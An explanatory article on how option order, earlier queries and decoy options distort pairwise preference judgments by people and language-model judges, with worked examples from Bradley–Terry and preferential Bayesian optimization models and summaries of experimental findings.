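# Context effects on pairwise judgments during sequential preference queries

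## Pairwise queries and the latent utility model

A pairwise query asks a person or a language model to choose between two options. With enough of these choices, a statistical model can estimate how much the chooser values every option in a set, including options that were never shown. Engineers use this technique when nobody can score the options directly. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) mentions animators who pick the more realistic of two images, and people who try two gaits in a robotic exoskeleton and report which felt more comfortable. Chatbot developers train their models on choices between two replies.

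Many of these methods are adaptive: a program uses the answers so far to choose the next pair, which usually saves many questions. The methods assume that each answer is a noisy reading of a fixed latent utility, an unobserved number attached to each option. Under this assumption, the order of the options and what the chooser saw five minutes ago should not affect the choice, but sometimes they do. A context effect is a change in the choice between the same two options caused by their order, other options on show, or the history (all the queries and answers before the current one). How far the estimated utilities can be trusted depends on the size of these effects and how adaptive selection influences them.

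### The answer model

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two computers that differ only in memory and price. Computer x has 32 gigabytes and costs $1,200. Computer y has 16 gigabytes and costs $900. Neither is better on both counts, so the choice depends on what the buyer thinks memory is worth. The standard model of her answer is

P(x chosen over y) = σ(u(x) − u(y)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

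where u is her latent utility and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Say her utility rises by 0.1 for each gigabyte and falls by 0.004 for each dollar, so that a gigabyte is worth $25 to her. The 16 extra gigabytes of x add 1.6, the extra $300 takes away 1.2, and the utility gap is 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.60, she picks x about 60% of the time. A gap of zero would give 50%, and a gap of 2 would give 88%.

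The randomness can be pictured as a random disturbance added to each computer's utility at each query. The sum is the buyer's momentary liking for that computer, and she chooses the one she likes more. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) treats the classic versions as one family. Using a normal curve for σ gives the model the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, and using the logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Economists call these random utility models, which restrict choices among three or more options as well as within a pair. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) adopts the logistic version for its mathematical guarantees.

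Only differences in utility affect the answers, so adding 10 to both utilities in the formula above, −1.6 for x and −2.0 for y, would change nothing. As Cattelan points out, two people can give identical answers even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. The utility scale is also relative to the buyer's own inconsistency, or noise. Astudillo and colleagues divide utilities by a noise level λ before applying the logistic function. With λ at 0.5, the same gap of 0.4 counts as 0.8, and the buyer picks x 69% of the time. But the answers can't distinguish a less noisy buyer from one with larger utility gaps because, as Wu and Gardner (2026) note in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, the scale of the utility function can absorb the noise parameter.

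### The search loop

Preferential Bayesian optimization searches for the best option by modeling latent utility from pairwise answers and choosing each new pair based on the answers so far. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) named the method, but *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) had already described a working version with human users.

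The search starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions the buyer might have. In practice this is nearly always a Gaussian process, under which the utilities of any finite set of options follow a joint normal distribution and similar options tend to have similar utilities. An answer about a 32-gigabyte computer therefore also provides information about a 24-gigabyte one. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example here uses a much cruder prior with just two utility functions, each with probability one half. A gigabyte is worth $25 under one, as above, and $12.50 under the other. The example also adds a third computer, z, for the search to consider.

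| Computer | Memory | Price | Utility if a gigabyte is worth $25 | Utility if a gigabyte is worth $12.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 32 GB | $1,200 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| y | 16 GB | $900 | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| z | 64 GB | $1,800 | −0.8 | −4.0 |

The program shows the buyer x and y, and the buyer picks x. A buyer with the $25 function would pick x 60% of the time and a buyer with the $12.50 function 40% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the $25 function rises from 50% to 60%.

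An acquisition function then scores every candidate pair by how useful an answer would be. Astudillo and colleagues propose choosing the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. For y and z that is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × (−2.8) = −1.60, since z is better under one function and y under the other. It is −1.76 for x and z, and −2.08 for x and y, so the program asks about y and z. If the buyer picks z, the probability of the $25 function rises to 83%, because the buyer would pick z with probability 77% under that function and only 23% under the other. The loop repeats until the program reaches its query limit, and the program then recommends the option with the highest expected utility. After these two answers that would be z, even though the buyer has never compared z with x.

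With a real Gaussian process the update has no exact formula, so Brochu and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable utilities. They also choose the next pair differently, comparing the incumbent, which is the option with the highest estimated utility among those already shown, with a new option. In the example, the second query would have been x against z.

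Choosing which pairs to show can more than halve the number of queries. Brochu and colleagues asked five people to find a target image among 38 computer-rendered materials by repeatedly clicking on whichever of two images looked more like it. They ran 50 trials with each of three ways of choosing the challenger. People needed an average of 18.40 clicks with random challengers, 17.87 with the most uncertain challenger, and 8.56 with the challenger that had the greatest expected improvement over the incumbent. The study was small, and because each person was matching a fixed target, it measured the speed of the search and provides little evidence about whether a person's tastes stay the same during a search.

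Researchers now use much the same procedure on language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and required them to answer only "A" or "B". They fitted a Thurstone-type utility to the answers and chose further pairs adaptively. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and pooled the results.

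### Two invariances

The answer model contains no term for the order of the options. González and colleagues express this as the condition that the probability that the first option wins in the reversed pair is one minus the probability that the first option wins in the original pair. If the buyer picks x 60% of the time when x is on the left, then under this condition she picks y 40% of the time when y is on the left.

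There is no term for history either. This is easiest to see in the update that Brochu and colleagues give, which multiplies the prior by one factor per answer:

P(u | answers) ∝ P(u) × P(answer 1 | u) × P(answer 2 | u) × …

Each factor depends only on the utilities of the two options in that query, not on earlier queries. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) makes the same assumption in another form, by drawing the noise at each query independently from the same distribution. Earlier queries and answers affect which question the program asks next, but the model assumes that, given the buyer's utility function, they do not affect how she answers it.

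In the example, suppose the program presents x and y twice and the buyer picks x both times. The probability of the $25 function rises from 50% to 60% after the first answer and to 69% after the second. But if she picked x the second time only because she remembered picking it the first time, her second answer added no information and the probability should have stayed at 60%. The program cannot distinguish these two cases because they produce identical data.

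Statisticians have long known that independence between answers is a strong assumption. Cattelan observes that it is natural when a different person answers each query and doubtful when one person answers many. A buyer who cares a lot about memory will keep choosing the machine with more of it, and a utility function fitted to her alone accounts for that completely. Dependence is a problem only if it remains once her own utilities are in the model. Even so, the assumption is close to universal in this literature. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes existing methods as typically attributing all comparisons to a single latent utility function, and offers a mixture of several functions instead. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) also use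 a mixture, after finding that language models make choices that no single utility with independent noise can explain.

### A general equation

Both kinds of failure fit into one equation. The logit of a probability P is log(P/(1 − P)), the inverse of the logistic function, so the standard model says that the logit of choosing x is simply the utility gap. Adding a term for each broken invariance gives

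logit P(x chosen over y) = u(x) − u(y) + γs + c(x, y; h).

Here, s is +1 if x comes first and −1 if it comes second, and γ is the position bias, a tendency to choose whichever option is in a given position. A positive γ favours the first position. The history is h, and c is its effect on this choice, which is positive when the history favours x. Swapping the labels x and y reverses the signs of the utility gap, s and c, so the prediction stays the same. When γ and c are both zero, the equation reduces to the standard model.

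Earlier models have included this sort of addition. Cattelan describes models of sports results that include a term for playing at home, and a study of animal fights whose model includes a term for the number of earlier contests each animal has had.

With γ at 0.2, the buyer with a utility gap of 0.4 picks x 65% of the time when it comes first and 55% of the time when it comes second, so she favors x in both orders. If γ were larger than the utility gap, she would usually pick whichever option came first. One can measure γ by asking about the same pair in both orders, with the history held constant, and taking half the difference between the two logits.

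Measuring c takes more work because it requires asking about the same pair after different histories, and there are very many possible histories. Suppose the queries so far have made the buyer more sensitive to price, so that each extra dollar now lowers utility by 0.006 instead of 0.004. The extra $300 for x then subtracts 1.8, while the extra memory adds 1.6. The gap has gone from 0.4 to −0.2, so c is −0.6, and she picks x only 45% of the time. An unrestricted c could reproduce any set of answers, so the equation explains nothing until experiments show which histories matter, in which direction and by how much.

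### Why ask for comparisons at all

Brochu and colleagues argued against asking the buyer to rate each computer from 1 to 10 instead of comparing pairs. They reasoned that rating scales differ from person to person and drift during a session, and that the first few items set the standard for the rest, but that people "do excel at comparing options". More recently, Kayal and colleagues have made the same claim about people who judge prompts for language models.

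Pairwise comparisons protect against drift in the rating scale. Suppose a computer's rating at time t is its utility plus a drift d(t) that affects everything rated at that moment. Two computers rated ten minutes apart then differ in rating by their utility gap plus the change in d(t) over that time. When the buyer compares the two side by side, d(t) is the same for both and cancels, as does any other disturbance that raises or lowers both options equally. Comparisons don't protect against changes in how the buyer trades off attributes. If the buyer's sensitivity to price changes, for example, the effect is larger for a $1,200 computer than for a $900 one, so it doesn't cancel.

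Yannakakis and Hallam tested order effects directly in *Rating vs. Preference*, an early study in which 76 children played pairs of physical games in both orders, rated each game for fun, and said which of the two was more fun. The study's order statistic runs from −1 (always favouring the second game) to +1 (always favouring the first). It was −0.38 for the ratings, which was significant, and −0.10 for the direct comparisons, which was not. In a second experiment, 36 adults reported seven feelings about a computer game. Order significantly affected the ratings for four of the seven and the comparisons for none. These results give the belief only limited support, because the adults' comparisons still leaned towards the second game for six of the seven feelings. With all seven pooled, the lean was about as large for comparisons (−0.11) as for ratings (−0.09), though neither was significant.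 With only 56 valid pairs of games, the test could easily have missed a modest position bias.

Later evidence that comparisons beat ratings is stronger, though it concerns accuracy and agreement more than context. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Rankings from the lawyers' pairwise choices had a mean correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for scores on a detailed rubric, and the choices took less than half the time. Single comparisons matched the intended order only about 67% of the time, and single rubric scores about 54%. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave the same experts the same Chinese paintings under both methods. Agreement among the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for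 comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. They still needed ratings to set an absolute scale, which comparisons cannot supply. Neither study's main comparison isolates the effect of what a judge had seen just before a given pair, so neither provides much evidence about c.

For language models, the advantage can reverse. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested judge models on texts with added features that the judges favour but that don't affect quality. The additions flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

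## Position and order within a pair

The position bias γ is the simpler of the two terms that the general equation adds to the standard model. If the two computers are identical, the utility gap is zero and the buyer picks the first with probability σ(γ), which is 55% if γ is 0.2, 73% if γ is 1 and 88% if γ is 2. A negative γ favours the second computer by the same amounts. "First" can mean earlier in time, further left on a screen or higher up in a prompt, and there is no reason to expect the same γ for all three.

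### An order term in the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a positive strength v, and x beats y with probability v(x)/(v(x) + v(y)). This is the logistic model with v = e^u. In 1977 Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended it by multiplying the strength of whichever option comes first by a constant. Writing that constant as e^γ gives

P(x chosen over y, with x first) = e^γ v(x) / (e^γ v(x) + v(y)) = σ(u(x) − u(y) + γ),

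which is the general equation without the history term. A γ of 1 multiplies the first option's strength by about 2.7. The maximum-likelihood estimate of γ is the value at which the model predicts exactly as many wins for first options as the data contain.

A further term allows for ties. With x first, the probabilities of "x", "y" and "tie" are proportional to e^γ v(x), v(y) and ν√(e^γ v(x) v(y)), where ν sets how readily the chooser declares a tie. The ratio of the first two probabilities doesn't involve ν, so γ means the same as it does in the model without ties.

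Estimating γ requires answers in both orders. If x always comes first, the answers give only the sum of the utility gap and γ, so a search that always puts the incumbent in the same position can't separate the incumbent's utility advantage from the effect of its position. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that answers in both orders are enough to separate the utility gap from γ, since half the sum of the two logits is the utility gap.

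The proof assumes that γ is the same for every pair. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) instead lets the order effect vary with the strength of the options. Experiments on people suggest that this is sometimes necessary.

### Order effects in people

In 1860 Gustav Fechner reported that people comparing two stimuli in succession tend to overestimate one of them. Later experimenters found this time-order effect in judgments of weight, loudness, duration and brightness. It could affect any query that requires the chooser to try one option after the other, such as a comparison of two exoskeleton gaits.

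One explanation is that people don't compare the second item with the first alone. In the Internal Reference Model, a person blends the first item with a running average of earlier ones and judges the second item against the blend. On trial n the blend is

I(n) = g I(n−1) + (1 − g) X₁(n),

where X₁ is the person's impression of the first item and g, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the past. If g is zero, the person simply compares the two items. Suppose instead that g is 0.5 and the running average is 500 milliseconds. The person hears a tone of 600 milliseconds and then one of 560. The blend is 550, so the second tone seems longer, although it is shorter.

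The model predicts that people discriminate better when a constant standard comes first, because a varying first item keeps disturbing the running average. Twenty-four listeners compared a 500-millisecond burst of noise with bursts of 400 to 600 milliseconds. To judge correctly about three times in four, they needed a difference of 53 milliseconds when the standard came first and 104 when it came second, which implies that g was roughly one half. The length of the previous trial's varying burst also shifted their judgments, but only when the varying burst came first, as the model predicts. But they showed no significant overall tendency to judge the first burst longer or shorter. A constant γ can't reproduce these results because it changes the point at which two items seem equal but doesn't change sensitivity.

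The comparison in this model can be rewritten as X₁ − X₂ + g(I(n−1) − X₁). The last term takes the place of γ, but it depends on the first item and on the history. If liking works the same way as duration, the first option's value shifts toward the recent average, which lowers it if the option is better than average and raises it if the option is worse. People would then tend to prefer the second of two good options and the first of two bad ones. Listeners comparing musical excerpts showed this pattern when both excerpts were pleasant and when both were unpleasant.

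Other experiments found different patterns. In Carney and Banaji's *First Is Best* (2012), people who saw two consumer items in quick succession were more likely to choose the first. The first option also had an advantage when the options were criminals, so this bias did not depend on whether the options were good or bad. Swedish students comparing printed words such as "apple" and "pear" tended to prefer the left of two attractive items and the right of two unattractive ones, the reverse of the musical result. But this happened when the wording of the answers made them compare the left item with the right one. When 168 students marked arrows instead, the two sides had equal weight. The direction of the bias in people therefore seems to depend on the timing and wording of the query, and no single γ would apply across tasks.

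The average position bias can be tiny for text shown side by side. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people compare two versions of a chatbot's reply that differed mainly in where an advertisement appeared, with the sides randomised. Excluding ties, people chose the left version 50.8% of the time when the advertisement had a sponsorship label and 50.9% when it did not, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.04. The standard deviation across annotators was five or six percentage points, but chance alone could produce much of that spread because the typical annotator judged only about 49 pairs. Biases in opposite directions on different pairs could also cancel out, leaving an average near zero.

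A person asked about the same pair in both orders may remember her first answer. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* by giving the two orders to different people. Their 20 graduate students compared answers to 50 questions, and the two verdicts differed for 14.5% of pairs in an easy set and 33.2% in a hard set. Those figures include ordinary disagreement between two people, so they are a poor measure of position bias.

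### The swap test for language models

A language model can judge the same pair twice without remembering its first answer, since each query can start a fresh conversation. In a swap test, the experimenter asks a model to judge a pair, exchanges the two options without altering their text, and asks again. A consistent judge picks the same option both times, even though that option has moved to the other slot. If the judge picks the same slot both times, it has reversed its verdict, and the flip rate is the share of pairs on which this happens. A judge that is allowed to declare ties can also be inconsistent by declaring a tie in one order and picking a winner in the other. Feng and colleagues' inconsistency rate and Ai and colleagues' swap error count both kinds of inconsistency, so neither is directly comparable with a flip rate from forced choices.

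Flips can also be used to estimate γ. If the two answers are independent and the utility gap is d, the judge picks the first slot twice with probability σ(d + γ)σ(γ − d) and the second slot twice with probability σ(−d − γ)σ(d − γ). The ratio of the first probability to the second is e^(2γ), because d cancels. Half the logarithm of the ratio of first-slot flips to second-slot flips therefore estimates γ, whatever the utility gaps between the paired options.

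*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the two kinds of flip separately. Four language models summarised 200 *Guardian* science articles, with each summary held to about a tenth of the article's length because judges otherwise favour longer ones. Four judge models then had to pick the better summary in 1,200 pairs, each shown in both orders. The researchers ran the whole test with the article above the summaries and again with it below them. Flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%. The last column below applies the formula to their figures.

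| Judge | Place of article | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Above | 52.3% | 1.0% | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Below | 7.2% | 25.5% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Above | 10.7% | 17.3% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Below | 10.2% | 35.8% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Above | 15.4% | 11.7% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | Below | 8.4% | 40.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Above | 19.3% | 5.9% | +0.6 |
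| GPT-OSS-120b | Below | 11.3% | 12.3% | 0.0 |

These values of γ are rough. The judges ran with little or no randomness where their settings allowed it, so part of what the formula treats as noise may be a fixed quirk in how a judge reads a particular pair. Even so, the effect of layout is clear. Moving the article from above the summaries to below them switched DeepSeek-V3.1 from strongly favouring the first slot to favouring the second. In seven of the eight rows, the favoured slot is the one next to the article. A γ measured with one prompt can therefore be wrong, even in its sign, for the same model with another prompt.

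Judges don't always favour the candidate next to the source text, though. Zhang and colleagues tested three judges on summaries with the source text above both candidates, and none favoured the first. Their bias parameter enters the log-odds twice, so γ is double their value, or about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is compatible with no bias, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. Claude-Haiku-4.5 picked the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one pair. A judge with a γ of −4.7 would choose the second of two equally good summaries 99% of the time, ties aside.

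Ai and colleagues gave eight judge models the same advertisement pairs as their human annotators. The swap error averaged 31.4% over six questions about each pair and both labelling conditions, and ranged from 24.4% for Grok-4.1 to 44.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers also fitted the Davidson–Beaver model with ties to each judge's overall preferences. Six of the eight judges favoured the second version, with γ as low as −0.87 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Llama-4-Maverick favoured the first, with γ at 0.24 when the advertisement had a label and 0.47 when it had none. These estimates probably understate the bias on any one pair, because the model gives each advertisement placement the same strength in all 258 conversations. Real differences between conversations therefore count as noise, which makes every coefficient smaller. Even so, most of the judges had a much larger position bias than the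 human annotators.

### Why close options and ties change the flip rate

A judge can have a high flip rate without a large position bias. Under the logistic model, a judge with no position bias (γ = 0) still flips on 48% of pairs whose utility gap is 0.4, because its two answers are nearly independent coin tosses. A judge with γ = 1 flips on 59% of them. When the gap is 4, the two judges flip on only 4% and 5% of pairs. In these examples, the utility gap affects the flip rate far more than the bias does. A judge with no randomness would flip on exactly the pairs whose gap is smaller than its bias, so it would also flip more on close pairs.

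GPT-5.4's results in the advertising study illustrate the difference. Its estimated γ for overall preference was about −0.05, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it chose the first version in 49% of decisions. Yet its overall preference changed for 13% of pairs with labelled advertisements and 23% of pairs with unlabelled ones. Those changes mostly cancelled out, so they would add noise to a fitted utility without biasing it towards either position.

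Feng and colleagues varied how close the options were. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, and in the hard set one model wrote all six. Thirteen judges compared every pair in both orders, and all were less consistent on the hard set. The most consistent, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gave mismatched verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones, while Llama-3.1-8B did so on 22.1% and 57.3%.

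Zarei and colleagues found a much weaker link. On a standard measure of textual similarity with a maximum of 1, the pairs on which their judges flipped averaged 0.876, and the pairs with consistent verdicts averaged 0.868. This is less of a conflict than it seems, because nearly all their pairs were close paraphrases and so varied little in similarity. Textual similarity is also a poor stand-in for the utility gap, since two summaries can share most of their wording while one of them gets an important fact wrong.

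If a judge has no position bias and its answers to the two orders of a pair are independent, noise can make it inconsistent on at most half of pairs in forced choices, or two thirds when ties are allowed. In a preliminary test on 1,120 pairs, Feng and colleagues found inconsistency rates of 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Noise alone could produce the first two rates, but the third exceeds both limits, so order must have affected Llama3-8B's answers.

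Allowing ties changes what the test measures, because a forced choice hides indifference. If a judge picks x 60% of the time, it may mildly prefer x every time, or it may prefer x 20% of the time and choose at random otherwise. Zhang and colleagues prove that no number of forced choices can distinguish such cases. An indifferent judge may also choose by position instead of at random, and Zarei and colleagues suspect that this causes much of the position bias in their data.

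When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to their original question, outright reversals fell in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, but total inconsistency rose in six. With the article above the summaries, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but another 26.4% were inconsistent because it answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. In the same layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 used "Equal" on only one pair in 1,200, yet its inconsistency rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Merely mentioning the option seems to have strengthened its bias toward the first slot.

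### Averaging the two orders

The usual precaution is to ask every question in both orders and pool the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they fitted utilities to language models. Pooling is better at identifying the preferred option than at measuring how strongly it is preferred. For example, the buyer's utility gap between computers x and y is 0.4, so without position bias she would pick x 60% of the time. With a γ of 1, she picks x with probability σ(1.4), or 80%, when it comes first and σ(−0.6), or 35%, when it comes second, which averages to 58%. With a γ of 2, the average falls to 54%.

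| Size of γ | x in favoured position | x in other position | Average | Gap implied by average | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.40 | 100 |
| 1 | 80% | 35% | 58% | 0.32 | 130 |
| 2 | 92% | 17% | 54% | 0.17 | 240 |
| 4.7 | 99% | 1% | 50.4% | 0.01 | 2,900 |

The last column gives roughly how many answers, split evenly between the two orders, are needed for the expected average to lie two standard errors above 50%. The bottom row uses the bias size that Zhang and colleagues estimated for Claude-Haiku-4.5. For a judge with a bias that large, pooling the two orders removes the bias towards one slot but leaves almost no information about a pair this close.

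Averaging the two orders always preserves the direction of the preference if γ is the same in both. The average exceeds 50% by half of σ(γ + d) − σ(γ − d), which is positive whenever the utility gap d is positive. Averaging also preserves the direction under the Internal Reference Model, provided the running average is the same both times. The two order effects don't cancel completely, but what remains only multiplies the gap by 1 − g/2, which reduces it by a quarter if g is one half.

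Pooling shrinks small gaps by a larger proportion than large ones. With a γ of 2, a gap of 4 gives an average of 94%, which implies a gap of 2.7. A gap of 4 is ten times a gap of 0.4, but after pooling it looks about sixteen times as large. A utility function fitted to the pooled answers would tend to rank the options correctly but exaggerate the large differences relative to the small ones. Shrinking every gap in the same proportion would do little harm, since the scale of a utility function is relative to noise anyway.

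Pooling also makes a biased chooser look like a noisy one. Van den Berg, Lindskog and colleagues (2017) make this point about experiments in which people judge which of two groups of dots is larger. The errors that bias causes remain in the data even when the groups are presented in both orders. Researchers often assume that using both orders cancels any bias, so they mistake these errors for imprecision in the person's sense of number. In the example, someone who saw only the 54% would conclude that the buyer hardly cares which computer she gets, when she has a moderate preference and a strong habit of choosing by position.

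Averaging the logits instead of the probabilities avoids the distortion. With γ = 1, the two logits are 1.4 and −0.6, and their average is exactly 0.4. But this requires knowing the probability of each answer, which can't be determined from a single answer in each order.

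## Decoys when options arrive two at a time

Options outside the query can also affect the choice. Suppose a shop adds another computer, w, with 24 gigabytes for $1,250. Computer w is clearly worse than x, which has more memory and costs less, but not clearly worse than y, which has 8 gigabytes less and costs $350 less. The attraction effect occurs if adding w makes buyers more likely to choose x. Researchers call w the decoy, x the target and y the competitor.

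### Why the effect breaks regularity

With three options, the logistic model makes each option's share proportional to e^u. The buyer who values a gigabyte at $25 gives w a utility of −2.6, so the model predicts that she picks x 49% of the time, y 33% and w 18%. Both x and y lose share to w, but the odds between them stay at 60 to 40. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

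Other random utility models allow the odds to change, because a new option may take more share from the options it resembles. But they all satisfy a weaker condition called regularity, which says that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing another. This holds because the buyer draws a utility for each computer and picks the one with the highest. Every draw in which x beats both y and w is also a draw in which x beats y, so x can't win more often against two rivals than against one. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) points out that regularity rules out the attraction effect. If adding w raised the share of x from 60% to 70%, no fixed distribution of utilities could produce both figures.

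Many experiments use a different measure, the target's relative share, which is how often people chose the target divided by how often they chose either the target or the competitor. The decoy favours one option on half the trials and the other on the rest, so without any context effect the average is 50%. A higher average shows that the decoy raised the odds of choosing the target over the competitor, but it doesn't prove a violation of regularity, since both options may have lost share to the decoy.

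### How a decoy can enter a pairwise search

Regularity is a condition on how choices from sets of different sizes relate to each other. Every set in a pairwise search has two members, so the answers alone can't violate regularity.

A decoy can still influence those answers in two ways. It may have appeared in an earlier pair, where the buyer compared x with w and saw that x was better on both counts before choosing between x and y. Or it may still be visible, perhaps in a row of rejected computers at the edge of the screen, so that she is in effect comparing three options. The history term c in the general equation covers the first case, and also the second if the history includes whatever remains on screen. Most experiments on the attraction effect show three options at once, so they provide direct evidence only about decoys that stay visible.

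### The replication dispute

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that the attraction effect depends on describing options with numbers. They ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or recognise at least part of what they were choosing, and found it in none of them. When people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, adding a watered-down grape drink lowered the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%, though the drop was only marginally significant.

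The researchers then kept the options the same and varied how they were described. A decoy raised the share of people choosing a risky gamble from 21% to 37% when they read the chance of winning as a number. When a shaded wheel showed the same chance, the share went from 34% to 35%. For televisions, a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when a rating gave the picture quality, and lowered it from 53% to 35% when a photograph showed the quality. The apparent reversal with photographs vanished when they repeated the study with about 4,000 web users, but the effect with ratings remained.

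Joel Huber, whose team first reported the attraction effect in 1982, replied with colleagues that a decoy can fail for several reasons. For example, people may already strongly prefer one option or may not notice that the decoy is inferior. Trendl and colleagues then designed a study of choices between films to avoid these problems. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025), they found an effect of precisely zero.

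A later and more systematic test supported the effect. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, recruited 2,293 people, about 2,000 of whom chose among three versions of each of six products, including laptops. A journal had accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. They used tables of numbers and bar graphs, two layouts and all six orders of the options, giving 24 conditions. The target's relative share was above 50% in every condition, and significantly so in 23. It averaged about 60% (62% for numbers and 58% for graphs). A share of 60% is a logit of 0.4, as large as the buyer's preference for x over y.

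The registered report doesn't refute Frederick and colleagues' results with drinks and photographs, because a bar graph still reduces a laptop to two attributes. Decoys are therefore a reasonable worry when a query lists specifications, as it does for the computers. There is much less reason to expect an attraction effect when people compare rendered images or exoskeleton gaits.

Display order also mattered. The target's relative share was 66% when the options appeared in the order decoy, target, competitor, and 56% in the order target, competitor, decoy. Hasan and colleagues suggest that people compare neighbouring options more, so the decoy helps the target most when the two are adjacent. But when the decoy is at one end of a row of three, its only neighbour is the middle option. A bias towards the middle option would produce the same ranking of the six orders, so the data can't separate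 the two explanations. Position bias can't explain the target's overall share of 60%, though, because the researchers balanced the orders.

### An explanation based on pairs

Eye-tracking studies suggest that people who face three options compare them two at a time, often on a single attribute. If so, the attraction effect may come from a series of these comparisons. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* presents a simple version of this idea, in which each option gets one vote for every comparison it wins and none for a tie.

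With the computers, the buyer easily picks x over w, because x is better on both counts. She finds x and y hard to separate, so neither gets a vote from that comparison. To compare y with w, she has to decide whether 8 extra gigabytes are worth $350. If she can't decide, x wins by one vote to none. If she readily sees that y is the better deal, x and y get one vote each and the decoy has no effect. The attraction effect therefore requires the target to beat the decoy more clearly than the competitor does. This could also explain the Kool-Aid result, since a watered-down drink is plainly worse than either normal one.

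The researchers tested the asymmetry with shapes, where each judgment has a correct answer. Sixty-one students judged pairs of rectangles by area, and pairs of star-like figures by how much more sand each would need to become a square. Students were more accurate on target–decoy pairs than on competitor–decoy pairs, by 18 percentage points for the stars and 8.5 for the rectangles. In three-way choices from a triangular display, the stars then produced an attraction effect, with a relative share of 53.7%, while the rectangles produced none overall.

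A fuller version of the model weights each comparison by how often the person makes it. Comparing either x or y with w more often helps that option. People set these weights themselves when they look at three options freely, but in a pairwise search the program sets them.

### Controlling the comparisons

Rath, Srivastava and Srinivasan (2026), in *A Self-directed Expanded Judgment Paradigm*, controlled the weights by blocking particular comparisons. Participants saw three blurred options and could reveal only two at a time. They had to click on the better option in each pair before it blurred again, and they could repeat comparisons as often as they liked before making a final choice among all three. In a first experiment, which used consumer goods and blocked no pairs, the target's relative share was 54.6% among 40 participants.

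The second experiment used pairs of bars, and participants had to find the option with the greatest total length. On each trial the researchers disabled one of the three comparisons. Before the final choice, the program showed each option alone for just long enough to equalise the total viewing times. The target and competitor had similar total lengths and the decoy was shorter than the target, so counting votes gives a clear prediction for each condition.

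| Blocked comparison | Votes for target | Votes for competitor | Target's relative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor–decoy | 1 | 0 | 57.2% |
| Target–competitor | 1 | 1 | 52.0% |
| Target–decoy | 0 | 1 | 42.0% |

The 52.0% was not significantly different from 50%, so all three results fit the prediction. The top and bottom rows are shifts of about +0.3 and −0.3 logits, which would move the buyer from choosing x 60% of the time to about 67% or 52%.

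Rath and colleagues preregistered their prediction that blocking the competitor–decoy pair would produce a different result from blocking the target–decoy pair, but the reversal below 50% was an exploratory finding. The study had only 20 participants because the evidence passed the preset threshold at the first check, and stopping early tends to exaggerate an effect. The researchers expect a weaker effect for attributes such as price and quality, where the competitor's advantage over the decoy is harder to see.

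Screen layout can have a similar effect without any blocking. In *Pair-wise Comparison Difficulty Mediates the Attraction Effect*, 36 people chose among rectangles arranged in a triangle. The target's relative share was 56.4% when the target and decoy were side by side at the base, and 44.5% when the competitor and decoy were there instead.

The blocking experiment resembles a pairwise search because participants answered a series of pairwise queries before their final choice. But that choice was among three options and came right after the comparisons. The results show that which pairs a person has compared can shift a later choice, but they don't give the value of c for a later query about x and y alone.

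### Options shown one at a time

In Trueblood and Dasari (2017), *The Impact of Presentation Order on the Attraction Effect in Decision-making*, students saw three rectangles one at a time, for one second each, and then picked the largest. The target and competitor had equal areas, and the decoy was a slightly smaller version of the target. Across 49 students, three of the six presentation orders produced an attraction effect and the other three reversed it.

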